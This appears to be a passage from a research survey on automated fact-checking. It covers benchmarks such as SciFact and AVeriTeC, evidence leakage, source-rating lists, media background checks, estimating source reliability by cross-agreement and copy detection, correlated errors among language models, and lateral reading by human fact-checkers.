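For scientific claims, *Fact or Fiction* (2020) introduced SciFact, a set of 1,409 claims and 5,183 abstracts, mostly from biomedicine. The researchers wrote the claims from sentences in which one paper cites another, so the cited abstracts could serve as evidence. They added abstracts on similar topics as distractors. As *RerrFact* (2022) explains, a program must decide whether each abstract supports the claim, refutes it or provides no information, and pick out the sentences that show this.

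Abstracts are closer to the original research than an encyclopedia is. But *SciFact* built its collection of abstracts around the claims to be checked, which made the evidence easier to find than in a real library. *SciFact-Open* (2022) expanded the collection to 500,000 abstracts. On this larger collection, programs developed on smaller ones lost at least 15 points on F1, a measure out of 100 that combines precision and recall.

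Annotators could not read 500,000 abstracts for every claim, so they checked only the top results of four programs. If all four missed a relevant abstract, it stayed unlabelled. The larger collection also contained abstracts that support only a special case of a claim. For example, a trial might show that a drug works for people with diabetes when the claim is about all adults. A program that counts the trial as support for the claim will overstate what researchers know.

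Later work has applied the same approach to more specialized fields. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) describes CliniFact, a test set of claims from clinical research.

### Claims that nothing contradicts yet

Even a perfect reference may contain nothing that refutes a new rumour. In *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022) illustrate this with a claim that making COVID-19 vaccines could kill half a million sharks. Reliable outlets would probably have reported this if it were true, but because it was false, nobody had a reason to write that vaccine makers would not kill sharks.

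The fact-checking website PolitiFact refuted the claim by tracing it to the false assumption that the vaccines use squalene, a substance harvested from sharks. Before PolitiFact published its article, a program using FEVER's labels should have answered "not enough info", and FActScore would have counted the claim as unsupported. A program with access to the article would have labeled it false.

To find out how common such cases are, Glockner and colleagues studied 100 false or mostly false claims that PolitiFact and Snopes, another fact-checking website, had investigated. They set aside 25 that depended on images, scam messages or similar material. Fact-checkers had refuted the other 75 in these ways:

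| Main reason for rejecting the claim | Claims |
|---|---|
| Its source or reasoning did not support it | 35 |
| Evidence contradicted the claim itself | 20 |
| It came from a source that was not credible, such as satire | 14 |
| No trusted evidence supported it | 5 |
| Experts rejected it | 1 |

A program that looks only for contradicting text could have refuted at most 20 of the 75 claims, or 27%. It can be hard to tell in advance which claims these are. Fact-checkers refuted one claim, which gave illiteracy rates for women in Morocco, by showing that it relied on a ten-year-old document. It sounds like a claim that official statistics could settle, but there were no comparable statistics.

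### Archives of earlier fact-checks

Once fact-checkers have published an article about a rumour, a program can match new copies of the rumour to that article, as Facebook's labelling software did. Matching is fast and works well for rumours that keep coming back, but it can't help with new ones.

Archives also make programs look better in tests than they are, because a program that reads a fact-checker's verdict only has to copy it. Glockner and colleagues call evidence *leaked* if it became available only because someone had already checked the claim. They looked for leaked evidence in MultiFC, a large test set that combines claims from fact-checking websites with Google search results. At least 69.7% of its 16,244 false or misleading claims appeared to come with such evidence.

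They then checked 100 of the remaining claims by hand and found leaks in another 32. Only 15 of the 100 had refuting evidence that did not come from a fact-check. Forty had evidence that supported the false claim, usually because the evidence was misinformation too.

To see whether programs exploit leaks, Glockner and colleagues trained a language model to predict PolitiFact's verdicts from search results alone, without the claims. Its F1 score was 59 on claims with leaked evidence and 23 on the others. Much of its apparent skill came from search results in which someone had already called the claim true or false.

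Excluding fact-checking websites removes only some of the leaks. For example, a search result from the image-sharing site Pinterest described a story about the country singer Merle Haggard's will as "fake news".

### The open web before a certain date

SAFE, a method that researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2024, splits a text into facts as FActScore does, but checks each fact against Google Search results. This gives it access to the open web, which covers more than any archive. However, search results change over time, so the same text might receive different scores on different days.

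AVeriTeC, a test set of real claims from fact-checking articles, also uses evidence from the web, but only evidence that was available before the claim. This rule is meant to keep out fact-checks of the claim, but it also excludes later discoveries. For example, a program judging a 2008 claim that compression stockings prevent clots after a stroke could not use the 2009 trial that found almost no difference.

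*The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest on 1,000 of these claims. Annotators had broken each fact-check into questions and answered them from web pages and the original fact-check. Contestants' programs searched a ready-made collection of about 1,000 web addresses for each claim.

The organizers had built this collection partly by searching Google for the annotators' questions and answers. On a sample of 20 claims, they tested how often different searches found all the evidence needed:

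| What they searched for | Claims with complete evidence |
|---|---|
| The claim alone | 6 |
| Questions written by a program | 9 |
| Questions written by annotators | 16 |
| All the queries used to build the collection | 19 |

The contest was therefore easier than checking a new claim, when nobody has answers to search for.

A verdict earned a point only if the program had also found enough of the annotators' evidence. The winner scored 33.17% and the organizers' own program 20.23%. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest contest, in which the claims combined images and text. The winner scored 54.55% and the organizers' program 11.36%. The higher winning score doesn't show that programs improved, because the claims were of a different kind and the 2026 contest required programs to find less of the annotators'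 evidence.

Without an evidence requirement, the scores would mean little. Annotators judged 78.1% of the claims in the 2026 test false, so a program that always answered "refuted" would have matched their verdicts that often. But the requirement makes the annotators' evidence another fixed reference. To assess how much South Africans drink, one person might look up the country's rank in Africa and another the number of litres per person. Either could be valid, but a program that finds one may get no credit if the annotator used the other.

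In 2025, human reviewers rated about 79% of the evidence they examined as mostly or very relevant, but found that 41% of it covered little or nothing of what the annotators had used. In 2026, the automatic grader's coverage scores correlated with reviewers' ratings at only 0.31. Two reviewers' ratings of the same evidence correlated at 0.50.

Programs also often give a verdict without enough evidence. When reviewers in 2025 judged a program's evidence insufficient, the program had still answered "supported" or "refuted" about 70% of the time. Rumours like the one about sharks are likely to produce such cases, because they spread before anyone has published evidence against them.

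The rule about dates also doesn't apply to what a language model learned in training. The 2026 winner used Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose training data ended in January 2025, and only 22 of the 352 test claims were newer than that. Most teams did better on the newer claims, so there is no sign that they benefited from having seen the older ones, but 22 claims are too few to rule it out.

### Lists of rated outlets

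The open web contains many unreliable pages. Reddit was among the most common websites in the 2025 collection, along with the BBC and the US National Library of Medicine. To filter such evidence, Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and colleagues assembled CREDULE in *Credible, Unreliable or Leaked?* (2024). It contains 91,632 articles, split roughly equally among credible outlets, unreliable outlets and fact-checking websites. They trained a classifier to tell the three groups apart, then applied it to the evidence in existing test sets.

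The classifier marked 21.4% of the evidence in the NewsCLIPpings+ dataset as unreliable and 14.1% as leaked. In the VERITE dataset, it marked 22.1% as unreliable and 35.3% as leaked. These are rough estimates, because the classifier used only titles and correctly classified 79.5% of those in CREDULE. For example, it labelled a Reddit post titled "Time Traveling to Pompeii" as unreliable, although the title contains no claim that could be false.

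Accuracy on titles rose to 91.5% when the classifier also received ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a volunteer-run website that rates news outlets. But the credible and unreliable labels in CREDULE also describe outlets, since the researchers did not check each article. The improvement therefore shows that two ways of judging outlets agree, not that the ratings help detect false articles. Chrysidis and colleagues expect that removing unreliable evidence would make fact-checking programs more accurate, but they did not test this.

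In 2023, Hause Lin and colleagues compared six sets of expert ratings of news websites and found that they generally correlated highly, which suggests that a filter's results don't depend heavily on which list its builders choose. However, the ratings may not be fully independent. Media Bias/Fact Check, for instance, takes fact-checks into account, and other raters may rely on the same ones.

Lists also have gaps. In *Generating Media Background Checks for Automated Source Critical Reasoning*, Schlichtkrull (2024) looked up 40 sources on Media Bias/Fact Check, which covers almost 7,000. It had reports on 29, and nine of those were incomplete or lacked crucial information. A program that drops every unlisted source would lose more than a quarter of these 40 without any information about their reliability.

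### How human fact-checkers choose sources

Professional fact-checkers start by trying to find the claimant's source. Where possible, they go back to primary documents, such as the text of a law instead of a news story about it. Glockner and colleagues cite a journalism handbook that treats "How do you know that?" as the central question of verification.

One claim was that the Biden administration would start spying on people's bank accounts in 2022. Fact-checkers traced it to tax legislation and found that the legislation didn't support it. The legislation contains no denial of spying, so a program looking for a contradiction would not recognize it as useful evidence. Its relevance is clear only to someone who knows that the claim is based on it.

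Fact-checkers can also use a biased source if they disclose the bias. The International Fact-Checking Network's code of principles, which Schlichtkrull quotes, requires members to disclose a source's interests if readers might reasonably think those interests affect the evidence. A government press office, for example, is a poor source on whether a minister broke the law, but a good one on what the minister said in a speech. A filter that removes every low-rated outlet can't make this distinction.

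Fact-checkers' own verdicts are not a perfect standard either. Glockner and colleagues cite a study that judged 11% of PolitiFact's rated claims uncheckable. They also cite Lucas Graves, who interviewed fact-checkers and computer scientists and concluded in 2018 that programs would not replicate professional fact-checking in the foreseeable future. Language models have since become much better at reading text, but this doesn't help a program that never searches for a claim's origin.

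### Describing a source instead of excluding it

Schlichtkrull proposes giving language models the kind of information that fact-checkers disclose. He was responding to cases such as a popular chatbot that denied war crimes after relying on Syrian state news. A *media background check* is a short text about a source that covers details such as its owner, funding, political leanings and failed fact-checks. The one for Natural News, an American website, explains that the site makes money from health supplements and promotes conspiracy theories. A model can still read the site's articles, but the check gives it reasons to be wary of them.

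Schlichtkrull's program writes these checks automatically. It runs seven standard web searches about a source, extracts an answer from each result, and has a language model work the answers into the text. He tested the checks on 20 questions about controversial topics or known misinformation. For each question, he found two web pages that disagreed.

Eleven researchers answered ten of the questions themselves, with background checks for some and not for others. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the difficulty of deciding which page to trust at 1.95 with the checks and 2.88 without. They then judged pairs of answers that GPT-4 had written from one of the pages, one answer with a background check and one without:

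| Judgment | With check | Without check | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer | 165 | 26 | 29 |
| Gave a better understanding | 69 | 56 | 95 |

Readers also found the answers with checks less misleading, rating them 1.57 compared with 2.58 on a five-point scale. The evidence that the checks improved understanding is weaker, because a difference of 69 to 56 could easily be due to chance. The study measured what readers thought of the answers but did not grade them for accuracy, so a cautious answer could seem less misleading even if it cast doubt on a page that was right.

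The best version of the checks, which used GPT-3.5 as the language model, included only 26.1% of the facts from Media Bias/Fact Check's reports that Schlichtkrull looked for. Part of the shortfall came from the scoring method, which found only 84.1% of the facts even when it compared the human-written reports with themselves.

Schlichtkrull acknowledges that the information in a background check comes from other sources, which might need background checks of their own. The method can help readers who already trust some sources, but it can't establish trust from nothing. Unlike a filter, though, it keeps the disputed page available to the model or reader, who can still use its evidence if the source turns out to be right despite a poor record.

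### Comparing several references

Some programs from 2026 search more than one place. To check a photo, fact-checkers often use reverse image search, which finds web pages that contain the same picture. Cao and colleagues report that a single search engine may find nothing, and recommend using several. The third-placed team added results from Google Lens to those the organizers had collected with another Google service, and reports in *AIC CTU@AVerImaTeC* (2026) that its program cost an average of $0.013 per claim. Akhtar and colleagues cite research in which fact-checkers name cost as a major factor in choosing tools.

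Evidence can also seem to be missing because a program failed to read it. The winning team found that some entries in the organizers' collection were empty, often because of login pages, and that others contained only menus or cookie notices. The team loaded the pages in an automated browser and recovered 24.4% more text about the claims and 15.7% more about the images. A program that counts missing evidence against a claim would have penalized some claims because of a technical fault.

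*Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (Xie and Ni, 2026) compares AI-written news summaries with three references: the original article, Wikipedia and the open web. Two language models from different companies judge whether the evidence contradicts each claim. If the evidence against a claim is strong enough, a third model rewrites that part of the summary with as few changes as possible. Xie and Ni report that this made the summaries more factually consistent.

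Using several references makes it less likely that a gap in one decides the verdict. But web pages often repeat Wikipedia, so a page that agrees with Wikipedia may not be independent confirmation. Two Google services might also miss the same pages.

Builders still have to decide what to do when the references disagree. For example, a news article may report that a company replaced its chief executive this morning, while Wikipedia and most web pages still name the previous one. If the program uses the majority answer, it will replace the correct name in the summary with an outdated one.

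## How can sources be rated without a fixed reference?

When two references disagree, adding a third doesn't solve the problem, because its reliability is also in question. Researchers have also tried rating sources by how well they agree with one another, whether they copy other sources, how their past claims turned out, and what outsiders say about them. None of these methods requires a trusted corpus, but each relies on some other assumption.

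### Letting the sources vote

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, present RA-RAG, a retrieval system that rates its sources by cross-checking them. It does this before answering any users' questions:

1. The developers turn claims in the documents into test questions. A document that blames COVID-19 on 5G networks yields "What causes COVID-19?"
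2. A language model answers each question once per source, reading only that source's documents. If they contain nothing relevant, it should answer "I don't know".
3. A filter changes any answer that the documents don't support to "I don't know". Another program groups answers that mean the same thing.
4. Every source starts with one vote, and the answer with the most votes counts as correct.
5. Each source's reliability, w, becomes the share of its answers that match the winning ones, leaving out "I don't know". If there are N sources, its vote is now worth Nw − 1.
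6. The program repeats steps 4 and 5 until the numbers settle.

To answer a user, RA-RAG goes down the list of sources, starting with the most reliable, until four have answered, then takes a weighted vote.

In one example, the question was when season eight of the television series *Shameless* would return. Of six sources, three had no answer, two gave November 2018, and one gave the correct answer, November 2017. RA-RAG had rated the two wrong sources at 0.26 and 0.32, which gave their votes weights of 0.56 and 0.92. It had rated the correct source at 0.89, which gave its vote a weight of 4.34, so November 2017 won.

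The filter in step 3 stops sources from getting credit for answers the model learned in training. When given irrelevant documents, a Llama model answered 26% of questions correctly without the filter and 4% with it.

Hwang and colleagues tested the system with nine artificial sources. Good sources told the truth 90% of the time and bad ones 10%. The table shows the share of correct answers on one set of questions:

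| Method | 1 bad source | 4 bad sources | 7 bad sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval | 61.2% | 45.8% | 29.4% |
| Simple majority vote | 74.0% | 63.4% | 32.7% |
| RA-RAG | 73.7% | 69.6% | 55.8% |
| Weighted vote using the true reliabilities | 74.5% | 69.9% | 55.8% |

RA-RAG did as well with seven bad sources as if it had known their reliabilities from the start. This worked because the bad sources didn't agree with one another. Each source had documents on about 60% of the questions, and a bad source picked its false answer at random from nine. On average, the true answer got 1.5 votes and each false answer got 0.43. A false answer could still win on a given question, but over 200 test questions the good sources matched the winners more often than the bad ones did.

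If the seven bad sources had all told the same lie, it would have averaged 3.8 votes against 1.5 for the truth, and the program would probably have rated the bad sources highest. The experiment didn't include coordinated lies.

Hwang and colleagues also rated two politicians and an account on the social network X by checking their claims against Google News. The estimated reliabilities were 0.18, 0.54 and 0.66, close to the 0.17, 0.61 and 0.74 from fact-checkers' verdicts and manual checks. But the news results may have included fact-checks of the same claims, which would have made the task easier. The researchers expect the method to work less well on specialized topics, where there are few sources to cross-check.

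Another approach, described in *Towards Consistency-Based Reliability Assessment* (Cholvy, Perrussel and colleagues, 2015), ranks sources only by how much each contributes to the contradictions in a set of reports. If three sources make a claim and a fourth denies it, the fourth is involved in every contradiction and ranks last, even if it is right. If no sources contradict each other, they all rank equally. The method also treats some background information as certain, so it still relies partly on a reference.

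### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Medical researchers sometimes have no trusted test to compare a new one with. Walter and Irwig cite a finding that about a third of medical articles evaluating diagnostic tests used no well-defined gold standard.

Dawid and Skene's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979) shows how to estimate each observer's error rates when nobody knows the patients' true answers. The algorithm alternates between estimating the true answers and estimating the error rates, much as Knowledge-Based Trust does with websites.

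With three sources and yes-or-no questions, a short formula can replace the loop. Suppose sources A, B and C make independent errors and are equally accurate whether the true answer is yes or no. We don't know their accuracies, but we can count how often each pair agrees:

- A and B agree on 74% of questions.
- A and C agree on 66%.
- B and C agree on 62%.

Let *m* be twice a pair's agreement rate minus 1, so that two sources guessing at random would have an m of 0. The three values are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. *Fast and Three-rious* (2020) uses a formula of this form:

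A's score = √(m for A and B × m for A and C ÷ m for B and C)

This gives A a score of √(0.48 × 0.32 ÷ 0.24), or 0.8. A score of 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect accuracy, so A's accuracy is (1 + 0.8)/2, or 90%. The same calculation gives 80% for B and 70% for C.

These agreement rates would be the same if the accuracies were 10%, 20% and 30%. To tell the two cases apart, we have to assume that the sources are mostly better than guessing, or check a few answers some other way. If we checked two of A's answers and both were right, the evidence would favour the higher accuracies by 81 to 1.

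Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed that two tests are enough if researchers give both to two groups with different rates of disease. The tests must make independent errors and have the same error rates in both groups. The results then provide six independent figures for six unknowns (two error rates for each test and a disease rate for each group). This method also has a mirror-image solution, which researchers can rule out only if they already know that a test is better than chance.

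The method was applied to two skin tests for tuberculosis, using data from 555 people in a school district and 1,322 in a sanatorium study. The estimated miss rates were 3.4% and 3.1%. Among 362 patients whose tuberculosis had been confirmed by laboratory culture, the tests missed 3.0% and 3.3%. The method worked well here, although two skin tests might be expected to share some errors.

Shared errors can do much more damage. Suppose A, B and C keep their accuracies, but B and C are both wrong on 12% of questions, instead of the 6% we would expect by chance. B and C now agree on 74% of questions, and the formula gives:

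| Source | True accuracy | Estimate if errors are independent | Estimate if B and C share errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% | 78% |
| B | 80% | 80% | 92% |
| C | 70% | 70% | 78% |

The best source now ties for last place. None of the estimates looks impossible, so nothing in the agreement rates reveals the mistake.

### Language models as one another's checkers

Developers often use several language models to check one another, but models share many errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%.

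*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77. It puts the typical correlation for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. If the three models are equally accurate, averaging their forecasts reduces error only as much as averaging 1.2 independent forecasts would. For three equally accurate people whose errors have a correlation of 0.2, the equivalent is 2.1 independent forecasts.

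Better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong. Choosing models from different companies does not guarantee different errors either. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) studies cases where two models accept the same false claim. If one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other 5%, both will accept 0.5% of them if their errors are independent, but 5% if the first model also accepts every false claim the second accepts. In tests of 15 models, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false.

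The researchers find some of these errors without an answer key by asking both models about a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. Suppose two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those they also accept the true one. The 6 contradictions prove that the models share errors. In the other 4 pairs, the models accept only the false claim, so the check can't distinguish their answers from correct ones. The check gives a minimum for shared error, and it works worst on models whose wrong answers don't contradict each other.

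### Detecting copying

Websites also share errors because they copy from one another. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues) mentions two false reports that spread this way, a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a claim that United Airlines had gone bankrupt a second time.

The 2009 paper that supplied Knowledge-Based Trust's accuracy model also introduced a way to detect copying from shared mistakes, the principle described earlier. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, compare how likely two sources' answers are if the sources are independent and if one copies from the other. In their main test, they assumed that sources are wrong 20% of the time on their own, that each question has 100 possible false answers, and that a copier copies 80% of its answers. These settings give the following probabilities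 for each question:

| The two sources give | If independent | If one copies | Effect on the odds of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same true answer | 64% | 76.8% | Multiplied by 1.2 |
| The same false answer | 0.04% | 16% | Multiplied by 400 |
| Different answers | 35.96% | 7.2% | Divided by 5 |

Suppose two bookshops list authors for the same twelve books, and we initially put the chance that one copies the other at 20%. They agree on ten books and differ on two. If all ten shared answers are true, the chance of copying falls to 6%. If one of the ten is false, it rises to 95%.

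The evidence is weaker if some false answers are popular. With only two plausible false answers instead of 100, a shared mistake multiplies the odds by about 8. A question about a common misconception might have only one plausible false answer.

The program can't detect copying without identifying the false answers, which itself requires identifying the sources that copy. It therefore estimates both in a loop, along with each source's accuracy. A source that copies an answer adds only a fifth of a vote.

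In a small example, five sources list where five researchers work. Two sources copy from a third, so a simple vote gives the wrong workplace for three of the researchers. Taking copying and accuracy into account gives the right workplace for all five.

Dong and colleagues then tried to find the correct authors of books sold by 877 online bookshops. They compared the results for 100 books with the names on the covers:

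| Method | Correct author lists |
|---|---|
| Simple majority vote | 71% |
| Weighting shops by accuracy only | 79% |
| Copy detection only | 83% |
| Both | 87% |
| Both, counting similar lists as partial support | 89% |

In a simulation where 80% of the sources were copiers, weighting by accuracy without detecting copying did worse than a simple vote. RA-RAG could have the same problem, because it weights sources by estimated accuracy but doesn't look for copying.

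Shops that many others copied were not especially reliable. A simple vote among the ten most-copied shops was right on only 58% of the books.

Copy detection also makes it harder to plant false answers, but not impossible. In another simulation with 25 ordinary sources, 1,000 sources that copied everything from one liar couldn't change a single answer. But four sources could change one answer when their leader was right about everything else and the others copied only 80% of its answers. Changing five answers this way took more than 700 sources.

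### Scoring claims that events have settled

Raters can also check a source's claims against later events, regardless of how many other sources agreed beforehand. This works best for claims with a date and a clear outcome, such as weather forecasts, election predictions and company profit forecasts. It works badly for vague claims and for most claims about causes, since no single event shows why wages fell.

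A weather forecast can be checked the next day and an election prediction within months, but a claim about a drug's long-term effects may take years to check. A rater also needs many results. Even with 100 checked claims, the margin of error for a source that is right 90% of the time is about six percentage points. If only ten of a website's claims can be checked each year, collecting 100 takes a decade, and the site's staff may have changed by then.

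A source can also build a good record on easy predictions, though raters can reduce this problem by comparing sources on the same questions.

It is unclear whether any commercial AI search system scored sources by checking them against later events as of December 2026. *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (Lu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes a research system that does something similar with feedback on its answers. A model answers from several sources' documents, and the user reports whether the answer was right. The program estimates how much each document contributed to the answer, then adds that amount to its source's score if the answer was right or subtracts it if the answer was wrong. A blockchain, a shared public record, keeps any one party from secretly changing the scores.

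With six artificial sources of differing quality, the system performed 10.7% better than one without these scores. But feedback is only as reliable as the person or answer key it comes from, and a user who asks a question often can't tell whether the answer is right. The score is also a running total rather than the share of answers that are right. If each document adds or subtracts one point, a source with 90 right answers and 30 wrong ones scores 60, the same as a source with 60 right and none wrong.

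Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon set their weights for types of source by hand and leave learning from feedback to future work. They suggest the time users spend on a page as one signal, but this might measure interest more than accuracy.

### Leaving the page to check it

Readers can judge a source without waiting for events by reading laterally, which means leaving a page to see what others say about its source. In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) watched ten professional fact-checkers, ten historians and 25 Stanford students evaluate live websites.

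In one task, fact-checkers, historians and students compared articles about bullying from two American organizations with similar names. The American Academy of Pediatrics has 64,000 members, while the American College of Pediatricians, which split from it in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples, has an estimated 200 to 500. All ten fact-checkers judged the Academy more reliable. Five historians were undecided, and 60% of the students preferred the College.

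One fact-checker left the College's page after eight seconds, searched for the College's name and read its Wikipedia entry, which linked to reports by newspapers and advocacy groups. Most historians stayed on the page much longer. Seven of the ten historians commented on the article's references, which made it look scholarly.

Another task was to evaluate an article on minimumwage.com, a site that a public relations firm had created while working for the restaurant and hotel industries:

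| | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the firm behind the site | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| Average time among those who did | 3 min 25 s | 6 min | 6 min 59 s |

The fact-checkers visited an average of six other sites before reaching a conclusion. They still relied on references, such as Wikipedia and the *New York Times*, but chose them for each case and often followed a claim to the original report. The method depends on such reports existing, so it works less well for obscure sources.

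The study was small, and it measured whether people understood who was behind a site, not whether the articles were accurate. A lobbying firm's article about Danish food prices could still give correct figures, but knowing who paid for it is a reason to check them elsewhere.

Readers can use AI to do this checking before they open a page. Caulfield's *Look before you leap* describes someone who searches for vitamin K and eczema and lands on a blog without noticing that it belongs to a company selling skin cream. Caulfield sees this mostly as a problem of relevance, because ordinary search engines mix shops, blogs and research to suit different users. The reader can first ask an AI system for a table of medical associations' opinions, with links, or ask it whether a journal is well respected.

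This saves time, but the AI system now both finds the sources and describes them. Caulfield gives examples but does not test accuracy. In the experiments described earlier, models' ratings of news sites matched experts' ratings only moderately, so a reader who never follows the links relies on the model's assessment instead of a check by outsiders.

### What each method depends on

| Method | What it has to trust | What defeats it | Main cost |
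|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual agreement | True answers attract more support than any one false answer | Shared errors and coordinated lies | Questioning every source, which took RA-RAG about 15 hours for 1,000 sources on one graphics processor |
| Copy detection | Independent sources rarely make the same mistake | Popular misconceptions, and liars who are accurate about everything else | Comparing every pair of sources, or about 385,000 pairs for 877 bookshops |
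| Track records | Outcomes are clear, and past accuracy carries over to new claims | Claims that never settle, easy predictions, and sudden changes such as a hacked account | Months or years of waiting |
| Lateral reading | Outside reports about the source, and the reader's choice of reports | Obscure sources, and outside reports that copy one another | A few minutes of a skilled reader's time for each source |
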